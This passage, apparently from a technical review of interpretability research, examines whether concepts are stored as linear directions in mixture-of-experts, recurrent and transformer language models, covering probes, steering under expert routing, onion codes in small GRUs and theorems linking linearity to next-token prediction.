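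A direction with 2,048 coordinates fitted to 64 sentences could be mostly noise. To check this, Reblitz-Richardson resampled the training pairs with replacement 200 times and refitted the probes each time. From the seventh layer of OLMo-2 1B onward, the average cosine with the original direction was above 0.8 for every foundation, with one narrow exception. In OLMo-2 7B, 110 of 192 directions passed that threshold. This check is lenient because each new sample reuses most of the original sentences. When Reblitz-Richardson estimated the 7B directions again from 30 independently written vignettes, five per foundation, their cosines with the first set were only 0.07 to 0.21 at one layer. These values are above the 0.02 or so expected by chance, but low enough to suggest that the directions depend heavily on the sentences used to fit them.

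The averages in the table could also be similar even if the models arrange the six foundations differently. Correlating the 15 pairwise cosines in OLMoE with those in OLMo-2 1B, as Jeong did with distances between emotions, would test more directly whether the arrangements match.

The dense and sparse models differed most clearly in how much noise it took to make their probes fail. On average, the foundation probes fell below 60% accuracy at a noise standard deviation of 5.0 in OLMo-2 1B and 2.2 in OLMoE. When Reblitz-Richardson scaled the noise to the size of each layer's activations, the ratio of the dense model's threshold to the sparse model's fell from about 2.3 to about 1.2, which supports the earlier suspicion that the raw gap mostly reflects scale. However, the dense model's scaled threshold was 10.0, the strongest noise tested. Its probes had not yet failed at that level, so the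 true ratio may be above 1.2.

### Estimating a direction inside one expert

A concept direction in an expert can be estimated by taking the mean difference over the tokens that the router sends there. *Decomposing Refusal Steering in Mixture-of-Experts Models* (Marbut, Wheeler and Olson, 2026) notes that this estimate is unreliable for experts that the router rarely chooses, because they have few or no outputs to average.

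Suppose the true difference has length 10, and each of 2,048 coordinates carries independent noise with a standard deviation of 1. With n tokens in each class, the expected cosine between the estimated and true directions is roughly

10 / √(100 + 2,048 × 2/n)

With 200 tokens per class, the cosine between the estimated and true directions is 0.91. In a layer that runs 8 of 128 experts, an average expert receives about 12 of the 200 tokens in each class, and the cosine falls to 0.48. For an expert that receives two per class, it is 0.22. Comparing these estimates would suggest that experts encode the concept along different directions even if the true direction were the same in all of them. If the concept affects routing, an expert may receive hardly any tokens from one class, and a large sample from the other class can't make up for that.

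Running every expert on every token solves the shortage of examples for each expert, but it also gives experts inputs that the router would have sent elsewhere. The resulting direction therefore describes what an expert can output, which may differ from what it outputs in normal use.

Reblitz-Richardson took this approach in the earlier study of noise in OLMoE, training one probe for moral content on each of the 64 experts in each of the 16 layers. Of the 1,024 probes, 1,020 scored above 75%, and the worst expert in the best layer reached 84.4%. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that OLMoE has no moral specialists. The result does show that the concept can be read from more than a small group of experts. But all 64 experts received the same input, and the concept was already readable from that input. Repeating the test on experts with random weights would show how much of the accuracy depends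 on the experts' training.

### Does an expert hold one concept?

*A Review of Sparse Expert Models in Deep Learning* (2022) describes early studies of which tokens reached each expert. Some experts mostly received punctuation, verbs, proper names or numbers. According to the review, however, the tokens an expert receives give only a narrow view of what it does.

*The Expert Strikes Back* examines individual neurons inside the experts. It trained probes for 58 concepts in 12 models, limiting each probe to a small number of neurons, sometimes just one. In mixture-of-experts models, a probe using one neuron often did nearly as well as one using 64, while dense models usually needed more than one neuron. Individual neurons matched concepts more cleanly in models that run a smaller share of their experts, such as Qwen3-30B-A3B (about 6%), than in Mixtral-8x7B (25%).

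This comparison favours mixture-of-experts models, because each concept's score comes from the best of 1,024 experts in OLMoE but the best of only 32 layers in OLMo-7B. Each expert's probe also used only the tokens that the router sent to that expert. More importantly, clean neurons make a model easier to read, but they aren't evidence that it represents more concepts as directions, because a concept spread over 50 neurons can be just as linear as a concept in one.

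The study also argues that whole experts perform narrow tasks, such as closing brackets in LaTeX. One language model wrote a label for each expert, and another used the label to predict which passages the expert was active in. Most labels had an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, above 0.8. *RouterInterp* (Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, 2026) points out that the expert was active in half of those test passages, so always answering "active" would score 0.67. In *RouterInterp*'s own test, the expert was active in 15% of passages, so the same strategy would score 0.26. The labelling method scored 0.38 on gpt-oss-20b and 0.31 on OLMoE in that test.

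Lasy and colleagues describe each expert with features from sparse autoencoders, chosen for their estimated effect on whether the router selects the expert. Explanations built from 45 features per expert scored 0.49 on gpt-oss-20b and 0.60 on OLMoE. The features for one expert often had little in common. For example, one expert responded to both C preprocessor directives and herbs and spices.

To measure how many topics each expert handles, Lasy and colleagues sorted feature descriptions into about 50 clusters by meaning and counted how many clusters each expert's top 20 features fell into. The average was 11.3 in a late layer of gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 in the last layer of OLMoE, compared with about 16.6 for features picked at random. They take this as evidence that an expert handles many unrelated topics. It is good evidence against one narrow topic per expert but weaker evidence against broad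 ones, because a subject like medicine could easily cover several clusters, and the experts' features fell into fewer clusters than random features would.

Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SAE Interprets MoE*, found more order in Qwen3-30B-A3B. They trained an autoencoder with about a million features on the summed output of the experts in each of three layers. An active feature's strength splits over the experts just as a probe's reading does:

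f_k = Σ g_i w_k·E_i(x) + b_k

Here w_k is the vector that reads feature k and b_k is its offset. In layer 30, the expert that contributed most to a feature supplied 51% of the positive contributions on average, while the largest routing weight averaged 23%. Some of that gap would appear even if w_k·E_i(x) varied randomly between experts, because the calculation always selects the largest contribution. Averaging each expert's contribution across the whole corpus avoids this problem. By that measure, for 85% to 93% of features in each layer, one or two experts supplied at least a fifth of the feature's strength.

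These groups of features were often coherent. A language model classified 86.7% of the sampled features of expert 50 in layer 30 as concerning Java development, compared with 1.9% of features sampled from other experts. Expert 72, however, covered both algorithms and physical fitness.

The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Lasy and colleagues chose features that predict when an expert runs, while Zhuo and colleagues chose features that the expert writes. An expert may run on varied text and still make most of its contribution on one subject. The models also differ. Qwen3-30B-A3B has 128 experts per layer, compared with 64 in OLMoE and 32 in gpt-oss-20b, so its experts can be more specialized. Applying both measures to one model would separate the effect of the measure from that of the model.

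For studying a concept direction, the formula is more useful than the labels. Replacing w_k with the weights of a truthfulness probe shows how much each expert adds to the probe's truthfulness score, without training an autoencoder.

Bistras and Johnson tested whether an autoencoder reconstructs expert outputs better when it uses the identity of the expert that produced them. They gave each of the 128 experts in one layer of Gemma 4 26B-A4B its own dictionary of 512 features. These dictionaries explained 51.8% of the variance in the experts' outputs, compared with 38.7% when they shuffled which dictionary was paired with which expert for every sequence. Dictionaries of the same total size that used only the expert's rank in the router's choice, not its identity, explained 48.1%. Some of the advantage of using identity comes from the limited subspace that each expert can reach, and they did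 not test whether people can interpret the features. The result gives reason to expect different experts to write along different directions, so a concept direction from one expert may not transfer to another.

### What the router reads

The router's vector for expert i, r_i, is a direction in the residual stream, and training ties it to that expert. *Routers Learn the Geometry of Their Experts* (Ahrac, Hochwald and Geva, 2026) shows from the gradients that when expert i runs on a token with input x, the language-modelling loss changes both r_i and the expert's input weights by multiples of x. Both therefore accumulate multiples of the same inputs. The paper also reports that, on the last tokens of 1,000 Wikipedia titles, higher router scores went with stronger activations at the expert's input in OLMoE, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base.

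The experts also use this direction. Ahrac and colleagues removed the component along r_i from the inputs of the selected experts in OLMoE, one layer at a time, while keeping the choice of experts and their routing weights fixed. In 15 of 16 layers, this raised the prediction loss by 1.6 to 54 times as much as the median increase from removing each of 32 control directions. Since routing could not change, the extra loss must come from removing information that the experts use.

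Many models add a second loss that spreads tokens evenly over the experts. Unlike the language-modelling loss, it changes every router vector r_i on every token. Ahrac and colleagues trained two models with a billion parameters that differed only in how they balanced the load. The average cosine between router vectors in three layers was between 0.57 and 0.63 with the extra loss, and between 0.13 and 0.32 with a method that instead adjusts a separate bias for each expert. A component that all the vectors share raises or lowers every score equally, so it can't affect which expert scores highest. To test whether routing depends on a concept, researchers should therefore compare the concept direction with differences such as r_1 − r_2.

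The router in OLMoE may respond to moral content more than Reblitz-Richardson concludes. The average routing probability for any expert differed between moral and neutral sentences by at most 1.8 percentage points, which Reblitz-Richardson calls negligible. But with 64 experts per layer, the average probability is only 1.6%, so a shift of 1.8 points could more than double an expert's share. The shift could also be partly due to chance, because it is the largest of 1,024 differences. Shuffling the moral and neutral labels many times and recomputing the maximum would show how often chance alone produces a difference this large.

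### Steering can change which experts run

Because the scores are linear in x, adding λv to x changes the score of expert i by λ r_i·v. In an example with two experts, the scores are the two coordinates of x, with x = (1.0, 0.8) and v = (−0.1, 0.3).

| λ | Score of expert 1 | Score of expert 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| 0.4 | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 0.6 | 0.94 | 0.98 |

The scores meet at λ = 0.5, and any stronger push puts expert 2 on top. In general, the switch happens at

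λ = (r_1 − r_2)·x / (r_2 − r_1)·v

provided the result is positive and the push favours expert 2. A steering vector normally enters the residual stream before normalisation. Normalisation of the usual kind divides all the scores by the same positive number, so it leaves their order alone unless the model adds a fixed bias to each score.

The router's scores change smoothly, but the output can jump when the top expert changes. Suppose only the top expert runs, and expert 1 lowers the score of the word "good" by 1 while expert 2 raises it by 1. If moving λ from 0.49 to 0.51 switches the top expert from 1 to 2, the word's score rises by 2, although the stream has hardly changed. If the experts' effects were reversed, stronger steering would suddenly work worse. Such a jump isn't evidence against a concept direction, because the concept can still be perfectly linear in the stream.

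When a layer runs several experts, the one with the least weight normally drops out first. In layer 30 of Qwen3-30B-A3B, the smallest of the eight routing weights averages 0.074 in Zhuo and colleagues' data, so one swap replaces about 7% of the mixture. Tokens also switch experts at different strengths, so an average over many prompts can look smooth even when individual responses jump. A replication should therefore plot some prompts separately.

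Changing which experts the router selects doesn't necessarily erase a concept. Reblitz-Richardson also added noise to OLMoE's router scores and probed the experts' combined output for moral content. In 8 of the 16 layers, the probe stayed above 60% accuracy even when the noise had a standard deviation of 10. The scores vary by only about 0.5, so noise this large makes the choice of experts close to random.

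A model's behaviour can be sensitive to changes in routing. *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* (2026) describes models that route each token by comparing its position in a routing space with a centroid for each expert. Moving the position towards one expert's centroid raised the probability of time-related words from 0.17 to 0.49 and improved the prediction of the text. Similar changes raised the probability of number words by 63% and of place words by 41%, but of discourse words by only 7%. These edits work by changing which experts the model uses and how it weights them, so rerouting alone can look like successful steering of a topic.

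*Routes of Reasoning* (2026) applies a more abrupt version to reasoning behaviour. The method switches an expert on by setting its score just above the highest score for that token, and off by setting it just below the lowest. The model then chooses and weights its experts as usual. If the reasoning style changes after this edit, then the selection of experts affects it. But because the edit doesn't add a concept vector to the stream, the change doesn't show that the style has a direction.

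Additive steering of the residual stream works in mixture-of-experts models. Marbut and colleagues found a refusal direction in the residual stream of three open mixture-of-experts models, and single experts account for part of its effect.

For a harmless trait such as sentiment or the language of the reply, a researcher could separate the direct effect of a vector from the effect of rerouting with three runs on the same text:

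1. Add the vector and let the router choose freely.
2. Add the vector, but force the experts and weights from an unsteered run.
3. Leave the stream alone, but force the experts and weights from the first run.

If most of the effect remains in the second run, the vector works much as it would in a dense model. If the third run reproduces the effect, the vector works mainly by changing which experts are chosen. The forced expert choices must cover every later layer, because the vector can change the routing in all of them. In hybrids with experts, such as Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, the vector can also affect later tokens through the recurrent state, so fixing the expert choices removes only one of the indirect paths.

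In OLMoE, removing the part of v that lies along the 64 router vectors leaves 1,984 of 2,048 dimensions and keeps the order of the router's scores at that layer unchanged. But the trimmed vector could fail because it has lost part of the concept, since Ahrac and colleagues' ablation suggests that the router directions also carry information the experts use.

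## Checking for representations that linear methods miss

Probes, steering vectors and sparse autoencoders all look for directions, so many successes can't establish the strong form of the linear representation hypothesis. Failures are inconclusive too. *Lost in State Space* (2026) describes probes on the final recurrent state of Mamba-130M that always predicted the most common class. The model's representations of unrelated sentences had an average cosine similarity of 0.9999, and when activations are that similar, a probe can fail on a linear concept if its inputs aren't centred and rescaled. Steering can also fail when every concept is linear. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* points out that concepts can't all be at right angles if they outnumber the dimensions of the space, and the resulting overlap can make one vector work on some inputs and fail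 on others.

A more informative test starts from a specific non-linear code and compares edits that assume this code with edits that assume linear subspaces. The main counterexample to the strong form comes from such a test.

### Storing order by scale

Suppose a network has to remember two tokens in order, and its vectors for the tokens A and B are (1, 0) and (0, 1). It could store the first token at scale 1 and the second at scale 0.1. "A then B" becomes

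1 × (1, 0) + 0.1 × (0, 1) = (1, 0.1)

The network reads the sequence back by picking the larger coordinate, which gives A. It then subtracts A at scale 1, and the remainder (0, 0.1) gives B. A researcher can change the second token from B to A by adding 0.1 × (A − B) = (0.1, −0.1), which produces (1.1, 0), the code for "A then A".

| Sequence | State |
|---|---|
| A, A | (1.1, 0) |
| A, B | (1, 0.1) |
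| B, A | (0.1, 1) |
| B, B | (0, 1.1) |

These four states lie on a straight line in the order of the table, and the second token alternates from one state to the next. A linear probe can split the line at only one point, so it gets the second token right in at most three of the four cases.

Steering, however, works perfectly. The difference of means between states with B second and states with A second is (−0.1, 0.1), which is the vector that swaps the token. The difference vectors of the individual pairs are also parallel. In the terms used earlier, the second token is steerable and parallel but not readable. The same vector at ten times the strength changes the first token instead, so a researcher who only steered would be wrong to conclude that the second token has its own concept direction.

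### What small recurrent networks learn

Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, found this code in GRUs, the older gated networks that Jiang also tested. They trained GRUs to repeat random sequences of up to nine tokens drawn from 30 symbols. Each network reads the sequence into a state of 48 to 1,024 numbers, then repeats it one token at a time, taking each output token as its next input. Even the smallest networks repeated 95% of test sequences without an error.

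To search for linear subspaces, the researchers learned a rotation of the state and assigned each rotated coordinate to at most one position in the sequence. They then copied the coordinates for some positions from one sequence's state into another's. If each position has its own subspace, the output should change at those positions and nowhere else. They also tried subspaces for pairs of neighbouring tokens. Their third edit assumes that position sets the scale:

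h′ = h + s_j ⊙ (e_new − e_old)

Here e_new and e_old are learned vectors for the two tokens, ⊙ multiplies entry by entry, and s_j holds the scales for position j, which depend mainly on an exponential in j. The table gives the share of edits after which the network produced exactly the intended sequence.

| Edit | 48 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subspace per position | 0% | 0% | 1% | 18% | 91% | 100% |
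| Subspace per pair of tokens | 1% | 1% | 54% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Scale per position | 83% | 87% | 89% | 91% | 95% | 94% |

The largest networks have a separate subspace for each position. At sizes 128 and 256, subspaces for pairs of tokens work much better. Csordás and colleagues suggest that pairs help a network that receives its own output as input, because it can use the token it has just produced to look up the next one. At sizes 48 and 64, both linear edits fail and only the scale-based edit works. They call the code in these smaller networks an "onion representation" because the network must peel off one token to reach the next.

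The behavior of the network's gates is consistent with this account. At size 64, the gates that let in new input close gradually and together, so each token enters at a smaller scale than the one before. At size 1,024, different gates close sharply at different positions, so each token is stored in its own coordinates.

To check whether the search method fails on small states, the researchers also trained GRUs that received only padding, instead of their own output, while repeating the sequence. In these networks, the edit for pairs succeeded 95% of the time at size 64, so the method can find linear subspaces in a state that small. At size 48 the edit succeeded only 18% of the time, but that network had not learned the task well. The evidence for a non-linear code is therefore clearer at 64 than at 48.

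This control also complicates the explanation that small networks use the onion code because they have too few dimensions. Thirty symbols in nine positions make 270 combinations, yet control networks with only 64 dimensions solved the task perfectly with a mostly linear code. A small state seems to lead to the onion code only when the network also receives its own output, which allows it to subtract each token after producing it.

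The scale-based edit alone can't identify the code, because it also succeeded 94% of the time at size 1,024, where the linear edit was perfect. Each coordinate has its own scale, so the edit can imitate separate subspaces. The evidence for an onion code comes from combining a failed linear search, a control in which that search works, and a successful scale-based edit.

Replacing the linear probe with a small neural network would not have revealed the code. At size 64, a linear probe decoded 1% of sequences and a neural-network probe 4%, while a probe that subtracts one token at a time decoded 97%. These scores count only fully correct sequences, so a linear probe could still be reading the first token correctly, as it can in the two-token example. A replication should report accuracy for each position.

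### How much of the hypothesis survives

This refutes the strong form, because the size-64 network must store which token came second but has no separate subspace for it. The result is compatible with the weak form, since the larger networks use linear subspaces. The task is also synthetic, and its random sequences have none of the regularities of language. Csordás and colleagues note that an onion code suits reading a list in order or in reverse, but not looking up an arbitrary item.

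The code can also be read as still partly linear, because the state is a sum of fixed vectors, one for each combination of token and position, as in the strong form's formula. But "B first" contributes (0, 1) and "B second" contributes (0, 0.1), which point in the same direction, so direction alone can't identify the concept.

In *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, Zhang and McCoy (2026) provide evidence for such sums. They trained simple recurrent networks, GRUs and LSTMs with 256 units to copy or reverse six-token sequences, then replaced each final state with a sum built from token and position vectors. The networks still gave the right output 99.97% of the time on average, even though linear probes had missed some positions in the GRUs and LSTMs. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (McCoy, Soulos and colleagues, 2026) states that the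 position vectors must be linearly independent for a linear readout to recover every token exactly. The scales 1 and 0.1 can't meet this condition because one is a multiple of the other. Researchers replicating this work should therefore state whether they are testing for a sum of vectors or for a separate direction per concept.

A later experiment suggests that the two codes lie on a continuum. Momeni, Fried and colleagues (2026), in *Binding Phoneme Identity to Position in Neural Models and the Human Brain*, studied an LSTM that repeats English words sound by sound. Each sound's contribution to the state shrank with its position, as in an onion code, but its direction also rotated, so that the directions for distant positions were nearly at right angles. Edits meant to change a real word into an invented one succeeded 72% of the time when based on a code with both shrinking and rotation,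 63% with the onion code, and 0% with separate subspaces for each position. If the direction rotated by a right angle at every step, into a new dimension each time, each position would have its own subspace. Momeni and colleagues propose testing whether the angle grows with network size. If it does, that could explain the trend in the GRUs, but they studied only one trained network, so the link to size is still a conjecture.

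### Could Mamba, RWKV or linear attention use the same code?

Decay alone can produce an onion code, but with the newest token on the outside, at the largest scale. If a linear-attention layer kept a tenth of its state at each token and every token used the same key, "A then B" would leave 0.1 × A + B. This order suits repeating a list backwards. To repeat it forwards, later tokens have to enter more weakly. In the one-gate version of Mamba's update, a gate of 1 for the first token and 1/11 for the second gives scales of 10/11 and 1/11, the same ratio as in the earlier two-token example.

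A GRU's gates depend on its state, so it can learn to close them over time. Mamba's gates depend only on the block's current input, according to *Beyond State Capacity* (2026), so it can't do this directly. A single Mamba layer would therefore give a token much the same gate wherever it appears, apart from the influence of the few tokens its convolution covers. For this reason, a one-layer Mamba would probably learn the backward onion code more easily than the forward one. In a deeper model, later layers could vary the gate by position if earlier ones have written the token's position into the residual stream.

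Keys make an onion code less necessary. Values stored under orthogonal keys occupy separate subspaces however fast they decay, and a head with 128-dimensional keys has room for 128 of them. Nine tokens would use little of this capacity, though a text of several thousand tokens might strain it. Gated DeltaNet's correction step reads the state, as *SDG* (2026) notes, but it removes old values stored under the same key, so it hinders layering.

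No one seems to have published a test for onion codes in Mamba, RWKV or gated linear attention. The nearest evidence is in *Emergence of Primacy and Recency Effect in Mamba* (Airlangga, AlQuabeh et al., 2025), which gave Falcon-Mamba-7B lists of short facts and found that it recalled the first and last ones best. The researchers then looked for channels in which most of the state loses less than 30% of its size over the whole context. Cutting these channels' memory at the first fact, in three layers, sharply lowered recall of that fact, while doing the same to an equal number of random channels had little effect. Early facts thus depend on particular channels, which looks more like separate coordinates than a shared direction. But the study did not compare the directions used to store tokens at different positions, so both codes remain possible.

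*Mimetic Initialization Helps State Space Models Learn to Recall* (2024) describes Mamba models trained to copy random sequences forwards and backwards, and these tasks would suit a direct test:

1. Train models with a range of state sizes, starting with very small ones.
2. Change the token at one position, record how the final state changes, and average over many sequences.
3. Compare these changes across positions. Cosines near 1 with varying lengths suggest an onion code, and cosines near 0 suggest separate subspaces.
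4. Confirm the result with both linear and scale-based edits, using a control model that does not see its own output.

The comparison should also include an untrained Mamba. *Dynamical similarity analysis can identify compositional dynamics developing in RNNs* (2024) reports that, on a simple task, the state of most trained Mamba models evolved much as it did before training, and that training mainly changed how the models read the state. An orderly series of shrinking scales could therefore come from the initial decay rates rather than from training.

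### Features that need more than one dimension

Language models represent some concepts in a plane instead of along a line. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, call a feature irreducible if no rotation and shift can split it into parts that are either statistically independent or never active together. They found that the dense transformers GPT-2 and Mistral 7B represent the days of the week in a circle.

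A separate linear probe for each day can succeed without revealing that the days lie on a circle, as with the four seasons. No single steering vector moves every day to the next, because the seven steps around the circle point in different directions and add up to zero. Engels and colleagues regard such features as linear in the sense that they fit inside a small linear subspace, but not as one-dimensional.

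Their search method would work on any architecture that has a sparse autoencoder. They group dictionary directions with high cosine similarity, rebuild the activations from one group at a time, and look for shapes in the result. A circle found this way still needs testing. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) moved an early activation of Llama-3.1-8B steadily around the weekday circle, and the model's behaviour changed in seven steps. Mentioning a time of day shifted the activation by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. The model seems closer to using seven separate states than a continuous ring.

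For recurrent and mixture-of-experts models, most of the evidence concerns numbers. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found that number embeddings vary with periods of 2, 5 and 10 in Mamba, Falcon-Mamba, Kimi Linear and the mixture-of-experts model DeepSeek-V3. Linear probes could read a number's last digit almost perfectly from the embeddings of Mamba-2.8B and DeepSeek-V3. But embeddings enter the network before any recurrent layer or expert runs, so these results don't show how those components represent numbers. The periodic pattern is also weak evidence on its own, since an LSTM's embeddings had the same pattern but linear probes trained on them performed at chance.

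A more relevant result comes from Mamba-2.8B. At a middle layer, a probe on the last token of a longer number identified the number's last three digits with a score of 98.7, where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect. This doesn't show that the model arranges the digits in a circle, because groups can be linearly separable without lying on one. *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (Rangamani, 2025) gives better evidence that recurrent networks can use periodic features. In networks trained on clock-style addition, removing one frequency did little damage, but removing several made performance collapse. Those networks learned only that task, though, not language.

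In mixture-of-experts models, the evidence that a multi-dimensional code affects behaviour comes from work on sentence structure. Zhang and McCoy built vectors for gpt-oss-20b that combine a word with its grammatical role, and used them to change the subject of a sentence. Across layers and token positions, the effects had a correlation of 0.9999 with those of copying activations from a real sentence with that subject. They edited whole activations, so the experiment can't separate the experts' contribution from attention's.

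## Inferring the cause of linearity from agreement between architectures

Many simple concepts are represented as directions in both Mamba and transformers, although the two architectures move information between tokens differently. Both learn to predict the next token, so this shared objective may be what makes concepts linear. A mathematical argument supports part of this explanation, but its assumptions limit where it applies.

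### From log-odds to directions

Let f(x) be the final activation for context x, after the last normalisation, and let g(y) be the vector that the unembedding uses to score token y. The score is f(x)·g(y), and the softmax function turns scores into probabilities:

p(y | x) = exp(f(x)·g(y)) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the sum of the exponentials over the whole vocabulary. Dividing one token's probability by another's cancels Z(x), and taking the logarithm gives the log-odds:

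log [p(y_1 | x) / p(y_0 | x)] = f(x)·(g(y_1) − g(y_0))

Suppose that in every context the log-odds of "king" over "queen" equal those of "man" over "woman". Then the two difference vectors have the same dot product with every f(x). If the activations span the whole space, only one vector can have those dot products, so the two difference vectors are equal. If one pair's log-odds are always a fixed multiple of the other's, the vectors are parallel but differ in length.

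In two dimensions, let "He is the" have the activation (1, 1) and "She is the" have (1, −1). Let the log-odds of "king" over "queen" be 2 in the first context, which is odds of about 7.4 to 1, and −2 in the second. The difference vector (a, b) must satisfy a + b = 2 and a − b = −2, so it is (0, 2). The same log-odds for "man" over "woman" give the same two equations and the same answer. These unembedding vectors have the required property:

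| | Royal | Not royal |
|---|---|---|
| Male | king (3, 1) | man (0, 1) |
| Female | queen (3, −1) | woman (0, −1) |

The argument fails if the contexts don't vary enough. With only the activations (1, 1) and (2, 2), the differences (0, 2) and (2, 0) both give log-odds of 2 and 4, yet they are at right angles.

Real word pairs also meet the log-odds condition only roughly. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (Nguyen and Leng, 2025) points out that "king" and "queen" are also neighbouring playing cards, so a text about cards can favour one over the other for reasons unrelated to gender. If a third coordinate tracks card rank, the differences might be (0, 2, 2) for king and queen and (0, 2, 0) for man and woman, which gives a cosine of 0.71.

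### The two theorems and their scope

*On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues, 2024) turned this idea into theorems. The theorems assume that text reflects hidden binary concepts, such as whether someone is royal and whether they are male or female. Each token stands for one combination of values, and each context fixes some concepts and leaves others open. For example, "The ruler of a kingdom is a" fixes royalty but leaves gender open.

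Their log-odds theorem concerns contexts that don't determine a concept's value. If the model has learned the same log-odds for the concept in all of these contexts, whatever the values of the other concepts, then the concept's difference vectors are parallel when projected onto the space spanned by those contexts' activations. This condition holds if the concepts are statistically independent in the training data, which is a strong requirement for real text.

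Their gradient-descent theorem doesn't need it. After a context that fixes gender as male, "queen" should have a probability of zero. Softmax never outputs exactly zero, so training keeps pushing the scores apart. Jiang and colleagues isolate this part of training in a simplified loss:

L = Σ [exp(−Δ·f_1) + exp(Δ·f_0)]

The sum runs over word pairs, Δ is the difference vector of a pair, and f_1 and f_0 are the activations for two contexts that specify only this concept, with opposite values. If f_1 and f_0 stay frozen, gradient descent turns every Δ towards the same direction, so the cosine between any two Δs approaches 1.

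For example, let f_1 = (0, 1) and f_0 = (0, −1). Each training step then raises the second coordinate of every Δ and leaves the first unchanged. Two difference vectors that start at (1, 0) and (−1, 0) point in opposite directions at first, but their cosine is 0.80 once the second coordinates reach 3, and 0.98 once they reach 10. The updates shrink as the scores separate, so with small steps it takes over a thousand times as long to reach 10 as to reach 3. Difference vectors in a real model can therefore be fairly loosely aligned even if their cosine tends to 1 in the limit.

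In a further version, training changes the activations too. If all the vectors start at right angles to each other and with equal lengths, the difference f_1 − f_0 also aligns with the word differences. The same direction then distinguishes two contexts and shifts the scores, so the concept can be both read and steered at the last layer.

Jiang and colleagues conclude that linear structure is "not specific to the choice of model architecture". They support this with simulations in a simple setting, where they generated random networks of three to seven related concepts and trained lookup tables for f and g, with no layers in between. The average cosine similarity between a concept's difference vectors was at least 0.97. Because the concepts were not independent, Jiang and colleagues attribute the linearity to gradient descent.

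Two features of the simulation made linearity easier to obtain than it would be from real text. Every conditional probability was between 0.3 and 0.7, so no concept strongly predicted another. A context that revealed a concept's value also ruled out every token with the opposite value, whereas few real sentences rule out a word such as "queen" entirely. In the transformer LLaMA-2, the difference between the representations of French and Spanish versions of a sentence aligned better with related word-pair directions than with unrelated ones, but the cosines were lower than in the simulations.

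*Implicit Optimization Bias of Next-token Prediction in Linear Models* (Thrampoulidis, 2024) analyses a more realistic loss, in which several tokens can follow the same context at different frequencies. The activations are frozen and only the unembedding is trained. If the frozen activations make this possible, gradient descent matches the log-odds of the tokens that occur after each context, while the weights that separate them from tokens that never occur grow without limit. This holds whichever architecture produced the activations. The result supports the assumption that training recovers log-odds, but it does not explain how the layers produce the activations, which is what most questions about Mamba and transformers concern.

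Both of Jiang and colleagues' theorems cover only the last activation and the unembedding. They adapt a formal definition by Park and colleagues which, according to *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), also applies only to the final layer. A network could therefore encode a concept non-linearly through every middle layer and make it linear in the last block. Most probing and steering takes place in the middle layers. The derivation also doesn't apply to a recurrent state or to the output of a single expert. Mamba is a partial exception because it uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding. If its unembedding differences are parallel, so are the differences in the residual stream before the first block.

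The derivation also needs pairs of tokens that differ in one concept. Nguyen and Leng note that truthfulness has no such pair, because no single token makes "The earth is flat" false. The theorems therefore do not cover many of the concepts that matter most for AI safety, even at the last layer.

### The inference in premises

Inferring the cause from a replication takes four premises:

1. The models have different sequence mixers.
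2. They share linear concept directions.
3. They share the training objective.
4. Nothing else that they share explains the directions.

The first three conditions are roughly true of Mamba and Pythia, although the evidence for the second is mostly about simple concepts. Hybrid models only partly satisfy the first because they keep some attention layers.

The argument depends mostly on the fourth premise. Mamba and Pythia use different mixers but the same training objective. Comparing them can show that concept directions don't require attention, but not that they require next-token prediction, because neither model was trained any other way. Anything else the models share is an equally good candidate for the cause, and testing each candidate requires a different comparison.

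| Rival explanation | Comparison that would test it |
|---|---|
| Residual stream | Next-token predictors with and without one |
| Linear unembedding with softmax | The same network with another readout or loss |
| Gradient descent | The same kind of representation fitted by another method |
| Statistics of text | The same model and objective on altered text |
| Tools that find only linear structure | Tests that could also detect a non-linear code, with untrained networks as a control |

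### Recurrent models without a residual stream

Each block adds its output to the residual stream, so later blocks receive a sum, and a sum of directions is a natural format for them to use. Two older recurrent models without a residual stream also appear to have concept directions, which suggests that the residual stream is not the whole explanation.

Mikolov, Yih and Zweig (2013), in *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations*, studied a network with a single recurrent layer:

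s_t = σ(U w_t + W s_(t−1))

y_t = softmax(V s_t)

The input w_t selects one column of U, which is the word's vector. Everything then passes through the non-linear function σ, and no connection bypasses it. After training on 320 million words of broadcast news, the vector for "king" minus the vector for "man" plus the vector for "woman" was very close to the vector for "queen". The researchers also wrote 8,000 grammatical analogies, such as "see is to saw as return is to what?", and answered them by adding the difference between the first two words' vectors to the third word's vector. The best vectors, which combined several networks, got 39.6% right, while guessing would get a small fraction of a percent.

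Parallel word differences therefore don't require a residual stream. But the vectors come from U, before any recurrent computation, so they don't show that the recurrent state held concept directions. The log-odds argument doesn't directly explain the parallel differences, because it applies to V, the matrix that scores the output.

In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained a one-layer recurrent network, a variant of the LSTM with 4,096 units, to predict the next byte of Amazon product reviews. They found that one unit in its recurrent memory tracked sentiment. A threshold on that unit alone classified film reviews as positive or negative with 92.30% accuracy, compared with 92.88% for a linear classifier on all the units. Fixing the unit at 1 or −1 while the network generated text produced positive or negative reviews, although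 some of the negative ones contained positive sentences. Sentiment could thus be read and steered in a network with no residual stream between layers. But an LSTM adds each update to its old memory, so it still has an additive path through time.

The sentiment unit is also a problem for the log-odds theorem as a general explanation of linearity. The network predicted bytes, and no two bytes differ only in sentiment, so something other than matched token pairs must have caused the network to represent sentiment along one direction.

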